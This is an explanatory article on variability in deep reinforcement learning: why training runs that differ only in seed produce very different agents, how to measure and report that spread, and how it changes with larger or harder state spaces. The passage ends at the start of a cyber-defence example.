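# Deep reinforcement learning with large state spaces: unstable training, differences between seeds and misleading evaluations

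## How deep reinforcement-learning agents are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action in some environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a stock market), receives a number, called a reward, that scores the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this. Since the mid-2010s it has produced agents that play Atari games from the screen image, control robots, and play Go at a superhuman level.

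Agents trained in the same way can still differ widely in skill. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to swing a hanging pendulum upright in simulation. All 100 had the same code, settings and 10 million steps of practice, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. About 30 failed, scoring near zero on a scale that runs to 1,000, while most of the others learned the task. In another task from the same collection, in which a two-legged figure must stand, scores ranged from about 200 to about 900.

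Irpan (2018) had already reported this problem after training ten agents on a similar pendulum task, about as easy as such tasks get, and seeing three of them fail. Irpan compared this with supervised learning, which fits a network to a fixed set of examples with known answers. Supervised code that did no better than chance in 30% of runs would almost certainly contain a bug. Tanaka and Mahmood made the comparison directly by training two image classifiers 100 times each. The scores were close together and no run collapsed. These failures and differences between runs therefore have to do with how reinforcement-learning agents learn, which takes some definitions to explain.

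### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the pendulum, the state is its angle and speed, the action is a torque, and the reward grows as the pendulum nears the vertical.

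The set $S$ is the state space. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually a list of numbers or an image, which may reveal only part of the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door in front of it but may be in any of several places that look the same, each requiring a different action.

A policy is the rule that chooses an action given an observation. The agent follows its policy from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, which makes one episode. The return is the total reward from that episode, often with later rewards discounted:

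$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting favours policies that reach rewards sooner. Murphy calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return that policy $\pi$ earns from state $s$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew $Q$ for the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q$ in every state.

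### Why a table will not do

If a problem is small enough, the agent can store $Q$ in a table. Murphy gives the example of a column of five cells in which the agent moves up or down. The episode ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell, and only the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. The agent chooses between two actions in each of the three middle cells, so the table has six entries, all initially zero. After each move, the agent replaces the entry for that move with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the largest entry for the cell it reached. The first episode that ends at the bottom sets the entry for "down" to 1 in the lowest of the three middle cells. The second episode sets it to 0.9 in the cell above, and the third sets it to 0.81 in the highest. The reward's effect spreads backwards in this way, and "down" soon has the larger entry in all three cells.

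A robot on a floor of ten by ten squares with thirty doors, each open or shut, has 100 possible positions and $2^{30}$ arrangements of the doors, which makes about 107 billion states. With four possible moves, the table needs some 430 billion entries, and the robot would have to try each of them, most of them repeatedly. Yet the observation is only 32 numbers long, with two for the position and one for each door. A thirty-first door would add one number to the observation and double the number of states. Murphy uses the standard name for this growth, the curse of dimensionality. The pendulum is a harder case in principle, because its angle and speed vary continuously and no finite table can list all its states.

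A neural network replaces the table. It is a function $Q_w(s,a)$ with adjustable weights $w$, far fewer than there are states, and it produces an estimate for any observation, including ones the agent has never seen, by generalising from similar ones. Training an agent on Atari images would be impossible without this generalisation, but the guarantees that held for the table no longer apply.

### The temporal-difference update

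An agent could learn values by finishing each episode and noting the return it actually got. Murphy points out that such estimates are very noisy, since each one adds up many random rewards. The more common method, temporal-difference learning, revises the estimate after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap. Q-learning, the rule used for the six-entry table, updates $Q$ in the same way, with a target based on the next action with the highest estimated value, $r + \gamma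 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

Q-learning with a table provably converges to the optimal action values if it visits every state and action often enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Q-learning with a neural network has no such general guarantee, because of three features of the method.

The agent gathers its own data, so its policy determines which states it visits and so what it learns next. In Irpan's theory of the failed runs, a policy that happens to find good experience early improves quickly, while one that doesn't increasingly predicts that anything it tries will fail. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a small early difference between two agents changes what they experience, which changes what they learn, and so on until the agents have little in common.

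The targets also change during training because they contain the network's own estimates. Each update to the network therefore shifts the targets for the next update, which Murphy describes as the network "chasing its own tail". In supervised learning, by contrast, the label on a photograph of a cat stays "cat" throughout training.

Finally, updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Suppose a network has a single weight $w = 0.5$ and estimates the value of state A as $w$ (0.5) and of state B as $2w$ (1.0). The agent steps from A to B and gets no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for A is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the current estimate, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the update raises $w$ to 0.54. In a table, B's value would not change, so the target for A would stay at 0.9. Here B's value rises to 1.08, so the target for A rises to 0.972 and the gap widens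 from 0.4 to 0.432. In bad cases, estimates like these grow without limit.

Much of the design of modern algorithms is meant to contain these effects. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, combines Q-learning with a neural network. To stabilise training, it learns from random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer and computes targets from an older, frozen copy of the network. The $\max$ introduces a bias because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double Q-learning addresses this by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to score it. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends DQN to continuous actions such as torques, where the agent cannot compare every option, by training a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value.

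PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum runs, adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions more likely when they turn out better than a value network, the critic, predicted, and it limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy. PPO learns only from fresh experience. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses old experience, as DQN does, and adds a bonus for varied actions so that the agent keeps exploring. TD-MPC learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and estimates the return beyond those steps with a value function. TD-MPC2 is its more scalable successor.

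### What a seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed sets where the formula starts, so the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these numbers determine a training run's initial network weights, its exploratory actions, the samples of experience used in each update, and any randomness in the environment. In most experiments, changing "the seed" changes all of these at once, though a programmer can give each its own seed. A single program may also contain several random number generators. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) gives separate instructions for seeding the PyTorch software library itself, Python and the numerical library NumPy.

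Fixing the random seeds does not guarantee identical training runs, because the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most networks train can add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the result. Nagarajan and colleagues trained DQN five times on the Atari game Breakout with every seed fixed but the order of the GPU's arithmetic free to vary, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 12.41% of their mean. When they forced the GPU to work deterministically, all five learning curves were identical. Five runs are few, so the 12% is a rough figure, but any difference between runs with the same seeds must have come from rounding, which training then amplified.

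In a more extreme recent case, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained PPO agents to divide money among 103 Taiwanese stocks. They checked that two processes with the same seed start from bit-identical weights. Yet repeated runs of one seed on one device ended the test period anywhere from 83 percentage points below the benchmark to 307 above it. That range was 70% as wide as the range across 100 different seeds. Part of the spread comes from the stock market. Pairs of agents that started from the same weights and learned by imitating a trading rule shared nearly 14 of their 15 holdings on an average day, but their returns still differed by up to 311 percentage points. In most control tasks, policies that similar would presumably score much closer together.

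The simulator can also add randomness. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), which trains simulated characters by imitation, warns that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical runs in IsaacGym, a simulator that steps thousands of environments at once on a GPU. Careful engineering can remove this randomness, at least on one machine. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) rebuilt the link between the agent and Gazebo, a standard robotics simulator, so that each action takes effect at a fixed moment. They then trained a drone to hover in five PPO runs with the same seed, which produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with five different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

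A run is one complete training with one seed, and it produces one policy. The spread between runs is how widely final performance differs among runs that share every setting except the seed. Determinism makes a run repeatable but does not reduce this spread. Even a deterministic run may not repeat on a different machine or software version. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, and Nagarajan and colleagues got two different learning curves from one deterministic program on two machines. It is safer to treat a seed as a label on one draw from a range of possible outcomes than as a property of the agent.

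### From runs to a reported score

Researchers set an agent's hyperparameters before training. These include the learning rate, the discount factor, the network size and often a dozen more. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. Researchers usually try several configurations with a few runs each and keep the best. Lin and colleagues varied eight hyperparameters one at a time, trained each variant five times, and scored it on three years of held-out market data. They then retrained the best variant 100 times and scored those runs on a later period. The seeds used to choose a configuration are called tuning seeds, and the fresh seeds used to evaluate it afterwards are called test seeds.

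The experimenter then trains the agent, commonly in five runs according to Nagarajan and colleagues. Each run produces a policy, which the experimenter tests on a number of episodes with learning switched off. The original Breakout has no randomness, so a policy without random actions would play the same game every time. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore started each of their 100 test episodes from a different position. Haridevan and colleagues used 20 fixed episodes and repeated the test after every 50,000 of the 500,000 training steps. If the episodes vary between tests, the same policy scores somewhat differently each time. Running more episodes reduces this evaluation noise but doesn't affect the spread between runs.

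Papers also differ in when they score an agent. Skill rises and falls during training, and some papers report each run's best checkpoint instead of its last. In the Breakout runs that differed only in GPU arithmetic, the average score was 141.9 for the best checkpoints and 126.5 for the last ones. For their main measure, Tanaka and Mahmood run no separate test and instead average the returns of every training episode, so the score reflects how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. Scores from papers with different conventions are therefore hard to compare, even on the same task.

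Last, the experimenter averages. With $N$ runs and $M$ test episodes each, and $G_{ij}$ for the return of run $i$ in episode $j$, the reported score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G_{ij}$$

An agent's score is its average return over evaluation episodes, and a training method's score is the average of its agents' scores. The method's score may not match that of any agent it produces. If seven pendulum agents score 800 and three score 0, the average is 560, the same as if all ten had scored 560.

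## What differs between training runs and how to measure it

An average such as 560 usually comes with a "plus or minus" figure, which might describe any of at least four things that researchers call "variance". The first is the spread between runs, as when seven agents score 800 and three score 0. The second is the uncertainty of the mean, which is how far 560 may lie from the average over infinitely many such agents. The third is instability within a run, where one agent's skill rises and falls during training, as when it balances the pendulum after 8 million steps and drops it after 9 million. The fourth is evaluation noise, as when one finished policy scores 790 on one set of episodes and 810 on the next.

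These quantities do not always rise and fall together. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) introduced separate measures of variability over time within a run, between runs, and between repeated tests of a fixed policy. For each, they measured both the width of the distribution and the average of its worst outcomes, since a method can be consistent most of the time but occasionally fail disastrously. They trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robots. SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, had similar median scores during training, but SAC was more reliable by every measure. The finished policies of both were still relatively inconsistent between tests. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the same measures to agents that protect computer networks.

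### Why a standard error cannot measure spread

Chan and colleagues deliberately left confidence intervals out of their measures, because these intervals narrow as runs are added even if the agents vary as much as before. Suppose a training method produces agents that score 800 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is about 367 however many agents the experimenter trains. The standard error, which estimates the uncertainty of the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It is 116 with 10 runs, 37 with 100 and 12 with 1,000. An experimenter with 100 runs could therefore report 560 ± 37, although no agent scores between 523 and 597 and about three in ten score 0.

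A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the mean, also tends to narrow as runs are added. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval was about a quarter as wide with five runs as with two, though the agents had not become any more alike. A narrow interval from a few runs can also be due to chance. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

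A shaded band around a learning curve can show either the standard deviation across runs or the standard error of the mean. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses bands of one standard deviation across ten runs and distinguishes them from confidence intervals in the text. A standard-error band for the same ten runs would be about a third as wide, so without a label it could make the agents look about three times as consistent.

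The standard deviation at least describes the agents, but it summarises them well only when scores cluster symmetrically around the average. In the example, the range within one standard deviation of the average is 560 ± 367, or 193 to 927. That range leaves out every failed agent and extends well above 800, the best score any agent reached.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Real scores often look like this. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the pendulum, and 11 from a set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A PPO run lasted 10 million steps and a SAC run 1 million. Each algorithm used the same hyperparameters on every task.

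A run's score is the average over all its training episodes. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a PPO score averages at least 10,000 episodes and a SAC score at least 1,000. Averaging over that many episodes removes almost all evaluation noise, so differences between scores come almost entirely from variation between runs.

Some of the score distributions resembled a normal distribution, others had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check the results for departures from a normal distribution. Only about 32% showed no significant departure, and even those may not be normal. Chan and colleagues had already noted that training scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the level that successful agents reach.

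The mean and standard deviation can hide how often runs fail, most clearly for PPO on the pendulum task. There, 30% of runs failed, and their scores formed a peak near zero, more than one standard deviation below the mean. Anyone who saw only the mean and standard deviation would think such scores were rare.

The usual learning curve has a similar problem because it averages all runs at each point in training. On the pendulum task, no individual agent followed the averaged curve. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that each highlighted line shows an actual agent.

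### The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile

For a single number, Tanaka and Mahmood sort the runs on a task by score and measure the distance from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which covers the middle 90% of runs. They then divide by the range of scores on that task:

$$\text{90\% range} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}} \times 100\%$$

Tanaka and Mahmood call this measure "min-max IPR-90", where IPR stands for inter-percentile range. Control Suite scores range from 0 to 1,000 by design. The MuJoCo tasks have no such limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. The percentages for those tasks therefore depend partly on which agents they trained.

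In the example with scores of 0 and 800, the 90% range is 80%. How much of the distribution to cover is a matter of judgement. Chan and colleagues use the interquartile range, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. If only 20% of the agents failed, both percentiles would come from successful agents and the interquartile range would be zero, which is one reason Chan and colleagues also measure the worst outcomes separately. The 90% range would still be 80%, but it too would be zero if only 4% of agents failed.

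The plain range also needs many runs. A set of ten has about a 60% chance of containing none of the worst 5% of outcomes. A tolerance interval accounts for this by being wider when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the plain range because it is easier to interpret, but with only ten runs the tolerance interval probably reflects the uncertainty better.

They used the measure to compare PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, again with 100 runs of each algorithm on each Control Suite task. The percentages below are shares of the 0 to 1,000 scale, averaged over tasks.

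| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% range, all of training (21 tasks) | 29% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 90% range, last 100,000 steps (21 tasks) | 33% | 25% | 11% | 17% |
| Median score, all of training (48 tasks) | 29% | 26% | 40% | 41% |
| Tasks with a 95th percentile below 200 (of 48) | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

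In Tanaka and Mahmood's supervised tests, which covered an object detector and two image classifiers, the 90% range was at most 5%. They consider 5% a reasonable target, but the range for TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four reinforcement learning algorithms, is more than twice that. Normalising the networks' layers narrowed the range for PPO but mostly not for SAC.

The ranking of the four algorithms calls for some caution because PPO had 20 times as many training steps as TD-MPC, and the TD-MPC settings include task-specific adjustments, whereas PPO and SAC used one configuration throughout. The table shows how consistent each algorithm was with those settings, but not that planning with a learned model is what makes agents consistent.

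The averages of the 90% range also cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded every task on which the 95th-percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 200. When nearly all runs fail, they score about the same, so an algorithm that learns nothing looks consistent. Excluding only the tasks on which each algorithm failed from that algorithm's average gave similar figures: 28% for PPO, 19% for SAC, 13% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2.

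Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyzed about 27,000 training runs of SAC variants and other algorithms. They split the total variance of the scores into the parts due to the task, the configuration, the seed and the evaluation episode. They warned that a method that fails consistently has little variance between seeds. When they kept only the best quarter of each method's configurations, the shares of variance due to seeds and episodes rose.

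Excluding failed tasks is therefore sensible, but the averages then cover only tasks that all four algorithms can learn at least some of the time, and they don't show how wide the spread is on the hardest ones. A small range is hard to interpret without the median score.

Two algorithms can sometimes be compared clearly even when their scores vary widely between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, 100 times each on five Atari games. Their average 90% ranges were similar, at 17% and 14%. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile score averaged 49% of the scale and DQN's 95th-percentile score only 28%, so on average even a poor Rainbow run beat a very good DQN run.

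Reporting variance can make the spread between seeds look smaller than it is, because variance is in squared units. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience, describes the variance between seeds as small, with averages of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments. On a success rate between 0 and 1, those figures correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points. If the success rates followed a normal distribution, the 90% range would be roughly 16 to 22 percentage points wide, about the same as for SAC or TD-MPC2 in the table above.

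### Separating evaluation noise from the spread

Most researchers test a policy on far fewer than 10,000 episodes, so evaluation noise mixes with the real differences between agents. A simple model separates the two. Write the return of run $i$ in test episode $j$ as

$$G_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average of the training method, $a_i$ is how much better or worse than that the policy from run $i$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of one episode. Let $a_i$ have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ and $e_{ij}$ variance $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes for each, the reported average contains $n$ independent draws of the first kind of luck and $nm$ of the second, so its variance is

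$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{nm}$$

The variance of the average score is the variance between runs divided by the number of runs, plus the variance between episodes divided by the total number of test episodes. The standard error is the square root of this sum. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 between runs and 30 between episodes. Three runs of 100 episodes give a variance of $400/3 + 900/300 = 136.3$ and a standard error of 11.7. Testing each policy on 1,000 episodes instead shrinks the second term from 3 to 0.3, but the standard error only falls to 11.6. Ten runs of 30 episodes also use 300 test episodes in total, but give a variance of $400/10 + 900/300 = 43$ and a standard error of 6.6. Once each policy has been tested on a moderate number of episodes, only training more agents makes the average much more precise, and training usually takes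 the most compute.

All the episodes of one run share the same good or bad policy, so it is a common mistake to treat the 300 episodes from three runs as 300 independent results. That would give a standard error of about 2 instead of 11.7. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by averaging the episodes within each run first and counting only the training seeds as independent.

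Evaluation noise also makes the spread between runs look wider than it is. A run's score, averaged over $m$ test episodes, has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{episode}}/m$. In the example, the standard deviation between run scores would be 20.2 with 100 test episodes per run, close to the true 20, but 24.1 with 5 episodes and 36.1 with one.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured both components in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of a seven-by-seven map and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and 30 with an MLP, which has no memory. Each trained policy played 64 test maps once, then three more times with newly sampled actions. The LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of episodes, with a standard deviation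 between seeds of 8.7 percentage points. The MLP agents succeeded in 58.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

In a single round of tests, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for the LSTM and 37% for the MLP, so most of the variance came from real differences between seeds. The MLP's share was larger partly because its policies succeeded only a little more than half the time, which made the result of each episode less predictable.

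The maps were the largest source of variation, because some are harder for every agent. This does not affect a comparison in which all agents play the same 64 maps, but it matters for claims about performance on new maps.

Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent in the same runs had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive tests during training. This measure was much less reliable. For the LSTM agents, 76% of its variance was evaluation noise, and repeating the tests changed the result for 8 of the 30. When an agent is close to the threshold, a small difference in score can change the result.

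These shares come from one task, one algorithm and networks with fewer than 12,000 adjustable weights, so they can't be generalized to other settings. But the method is quick to repeat, as training took about five or six minutes per run on a laptop and the repeated tests took about one minute.

### Instability within a run

The variance formula treats the policy from each run as given, but that policy depends on when training stops. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares methods that store values in tables with two versions of DQN, using 50 seeds for each. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, a typical DQN agent's return had a standard deviation of 5.1 to 21.0 points, depending on the version and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the table-based method that the paper introduces. Scoring each run by its unsmoothed return at the final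 checkpoint widened the spread between DQN seeds. Some of the apparent difference between agents therefore comes from whether training happened to stop when the return was high or low.

Small changes to a Q-network can turn a good policy into a bad one. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) describes an agent that refits its Q-network in rounds and had a successful policy in round 18 and a bad one in round 19. The experimenters saved the training targets from each round and fitted the network to them 100 times, starting from different random weights. The resulting policies still differed widely in almost every round. Neither the training error nor the validation error, which measure how well a network fits its targets, predicted which policies would be good.

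Here only the network's initial weights differed, so neither changing experience nor shifting targets can explain the spread. *Moments Matter* (2026) proposes a related diagnostic, the distribution of returns that a policy earns after different updates to its weights. A wide distribution means that one more training step could turn a good policy into a poor one.

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a run has fallen from its best policy. Its measure, degradation, is the drop in score from the best policy so far to the current one, divided by the difference between the best score and the average score of all policies so far. If the best policy scored 800, the average is 500 and the current policy scores 650, the degradation is 150/300, or 0.5. It is 0 when the current policy is the best so far, and is capped at 1 when the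 current policy scores at or below the average.

One study trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each and tested every policy along the way from the same 500 starting positions. It compared three common rules for choosing which policy to report: the last one, the one with the best training returns, and the one with the best results in periodic separate tests. The chosen policy could be considerably worse than the best one from the run. The study recommends choosing by separate tests, with a limit on the computation they use.

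## What happens when the state space grows

A larger task might widen the differences between runs, but a task can grow in several ways. For the robot that moves among ten by ten squares with thirty doors, a thirty-first door doubles the number of distinct states. Placing the goal behind doors that the robot must open in the right order lengthens the path to the reward. A thermometer adds a number to the observation, which is irrelevant if temperature doesn't affect the task. A sensor that detects a previously invisible obstacle adds a relevant number without adding any states. Rearranging the walls before each episode means the robot needs a rule that works in every layout instead of one memorised route.

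An agent can cope well with one kind of growth in the state space and badly with another. Experiments often combine several kinds of growth, and most measure the average score more carefully than the spread between runs.

### The sample bound for tables

The standard theoretical result on the size of a state space concerns agents that store values in a table. Suppose that a learner can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, as often as it likes, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. With high probability, it can find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every state if it takes about

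$$n \approx \frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic terms. No method can do better than this on every problem.

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of states, but much faster with how far ahead the agent must look. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by 1,000. For the robot with thirty doors and four moves, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted error of 1 on a scale that reaches 10, the formula gives about 430 trillion samples. If the number of samples stays fixed, quadrupling the number of states doubles the error that the learner can guarantee.

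The bound describes a worst case, in which nothing learned about one state helps with another. A neural network generalises, so it may need hardly any extra data for a thirty-first door that rarely matters, and twice as many states need not require twice as much data. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a network will succeed with the amount of data it specifies, because a network's value estimates can diverge however long it trains. It leaves out exploration, since the simulator supplies any state on request, whereas an agent has to find its own way there. Finally, it describes the error that a method can guarantee rather than the spread between runs, which could be zero even if every run missed the target.

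The average results of a small experiment with tables fit the bound's prediction. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) describes agents trained to divide transmission power among the users of a simulated radio cell. The state is the quality of each user's channel, a continuous number that a table-based agent has to round. With three users, rounding to 3, 5 or 10 levels gives 27, 125 or 1,000 states. After 50,000 training steps each, average throughput was 3.24, 3.13 and 3.03 bits per channel use. Finer rounding gives the agent more information, so the decline probably comes from having more entries to fill. At 10 levels the table has 64,000 entries, 64 per state, which is more than the number of training steps. The standard deviations between runs were 0.15, 0.02 and 0.04, so the spread didn't grow with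 the number of states, but three seeds per setting are too few to measure it precisely.

### Longer paths to reward

The path to the reward can matter far more than the number of states. DeepSea, a task in a collection of small diagnostic environments called the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite), isolates this effect. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. The bottom right corner holds a reward of 1, which the agent reaches only by moving right all $N$ times. Each move right carries a tiny penalty, so until the agent finds the reward in the corner, it does better by moving left.

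An agent that moves at random makes all $N$ correct choices with probability $2^{-N}$. The chance that it finds the treasure at least once in $K$ episodes is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-N})^K$$

Each run scores 1 if it ever finds the treasure and 0 otherwise. The results below are for runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Correct choices needed ($N$) | Positions in which the agent chooses | Chance of success per episode | Chance that a run ever succeeds | Standard deviation between runs |
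|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28 | 1 in 128 | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 55 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 120 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 210 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The average falls steadily as the task grows, but the spread between runs rises and then falls. Almost every run succeeds at $N = 7$ and almost every run fails at $N = 20$, so the runs at each size have similar results. Runs differ most around $N = 10$, where 1,000 episodes are just about enough to find the treasure and whether a run finds it depends on luck. Tanaka and Mahmood's 90% range would be 0% at $N = 7$, 100% at $N = 10$ and 0% at $N = 15$.

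The spread therefore peaks at the limit of what can be solved within the training budget, and a larger budget raises that limit. Half the runs succeed when $N$ is about 10.5 with 1,000 episodes, and when $N$ is about 20.5 with a million. Doubling the size of a task could increase the spread, reduce it or leave it the same, depending on which side of the limit the task was on originally.

The size of the state space explains little of this. The grid for $N = 15$ has only 120 positions in which the agent makes a choice, so a table could easily hold them. An agent could learn the task quickly if every correct move earned a small reward.

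The calculation is a simplification because it describes an agent that never learns and counts one success as solving the task. A real agent changes its behaviour as it trains. In DeepSea, the penalty for moving right may make it try the correct path less often than a random agent would, while a good exploration method can find the treasure far sooner. A network may also learn very little from a single success. Most tasks reward partial progress, so failed runs do not all get the same score.

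### Agents that see different parts of a game

In *Unpacking Performance Variability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jang and Lee (2025) looked for a similar process in Atari games. They trained five PPO agents with different seeds on each of eight games, then let each trained agent play 30 episodes. For each game, they sampled 5,000 screen images from each agent's play and sorted all five agents' images into 100 groups by similarity. They compared pairs of agents using the total variation distance, which is 0 if both agents' images fall into the groups in the same proportions and 1 if the agents share no group.

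| Game | Lowest and highest average score of the five agents | Smallest and largest distance between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21.3 to 22.0 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Enduro | 701 to 874 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Pong | 19.3 to 21.0 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| Boxing | 92.1 to 99.7 | 0.25 to 0.99 |
| Alien | 824 to 1,394 | 0.50 to 0.87 |
| Qbert | 1,117 to 4,050 | 0.08 to 0.90 |
| Breakout | 41 to 344 | 0.78 to 0.91 |
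| KungFuMaster | 3,600 to 37,453 | 0.17 to 0.82 |

Jang and Lee conclude that agents perform differently because they explore different parts of the game. The contrast between Freeway and Breakout supports this, but the link is weaker in other games. Three of the five Qbert agents scored exactly 4,050, yet one of them saw largely different images from the other two (a distance of 0.83). The best and fourth-best KungFuMaster agents saw similar images (a distance of 0.21) but scored 37,453 and 22,820. The Boxing agents saw very different images, yet nearly all played well.

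The images also come from finished agents, so differences in what they saw may result from differences in skill. The worst KungFuMaster agent scored 3,600 in every one of its 30 episodes, and an agent that always loses early never sees the later parts of the game. Separating cause from effect would require recording what the agents see throughout training and checking whether their observations diverge before their scores do. Jang and Lee leave that for future work.

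In a second experiment, Jang and Lee retrained five agents on each of four games, starting all five from identical network weights. The Qbert agents scored 4,050, 4,010, 958, 873 and 800, while the Freeway agents again scored almost the same as each other. The distances between agents were about as large as before. At least in Qbert, chance differences in the agents' actions and in the game were therefore enough to produce a wide spread in scores, even with identical initial weights.

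Jang and Lee's explanation of why some games produce more spread than others resembles the DeepSea calculation. In Breakout, an agent that learns to send the ball behind the brick wall enters a high-scoring phase that other agents never reach. In KungFuMaster, an agent that can't defeat one type of enemy stays stuck near the start. Freeway has one simple goal, moving up the screen. The explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the rules of the games after seeing the results. They did not measure how many states each game has or vary that number. The agents received images of the same size in all eight games, so the length of the observation can't account for the differences between games.

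### More variation between episodes

Cyber-defence simulations allow a more direct comparison because the experimenter can choose the size of the network. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained PPO agents to defend simulated networks of 10, 20 and 40 computers (nodes). An attacker tries to take over one node at a time. At each step, the agent can make one node harder to attack or restore it to its original condition. Its reward is the share of nodes that the attacker does not control, and an episode lasts 100 steps, so the maximum return is 100.

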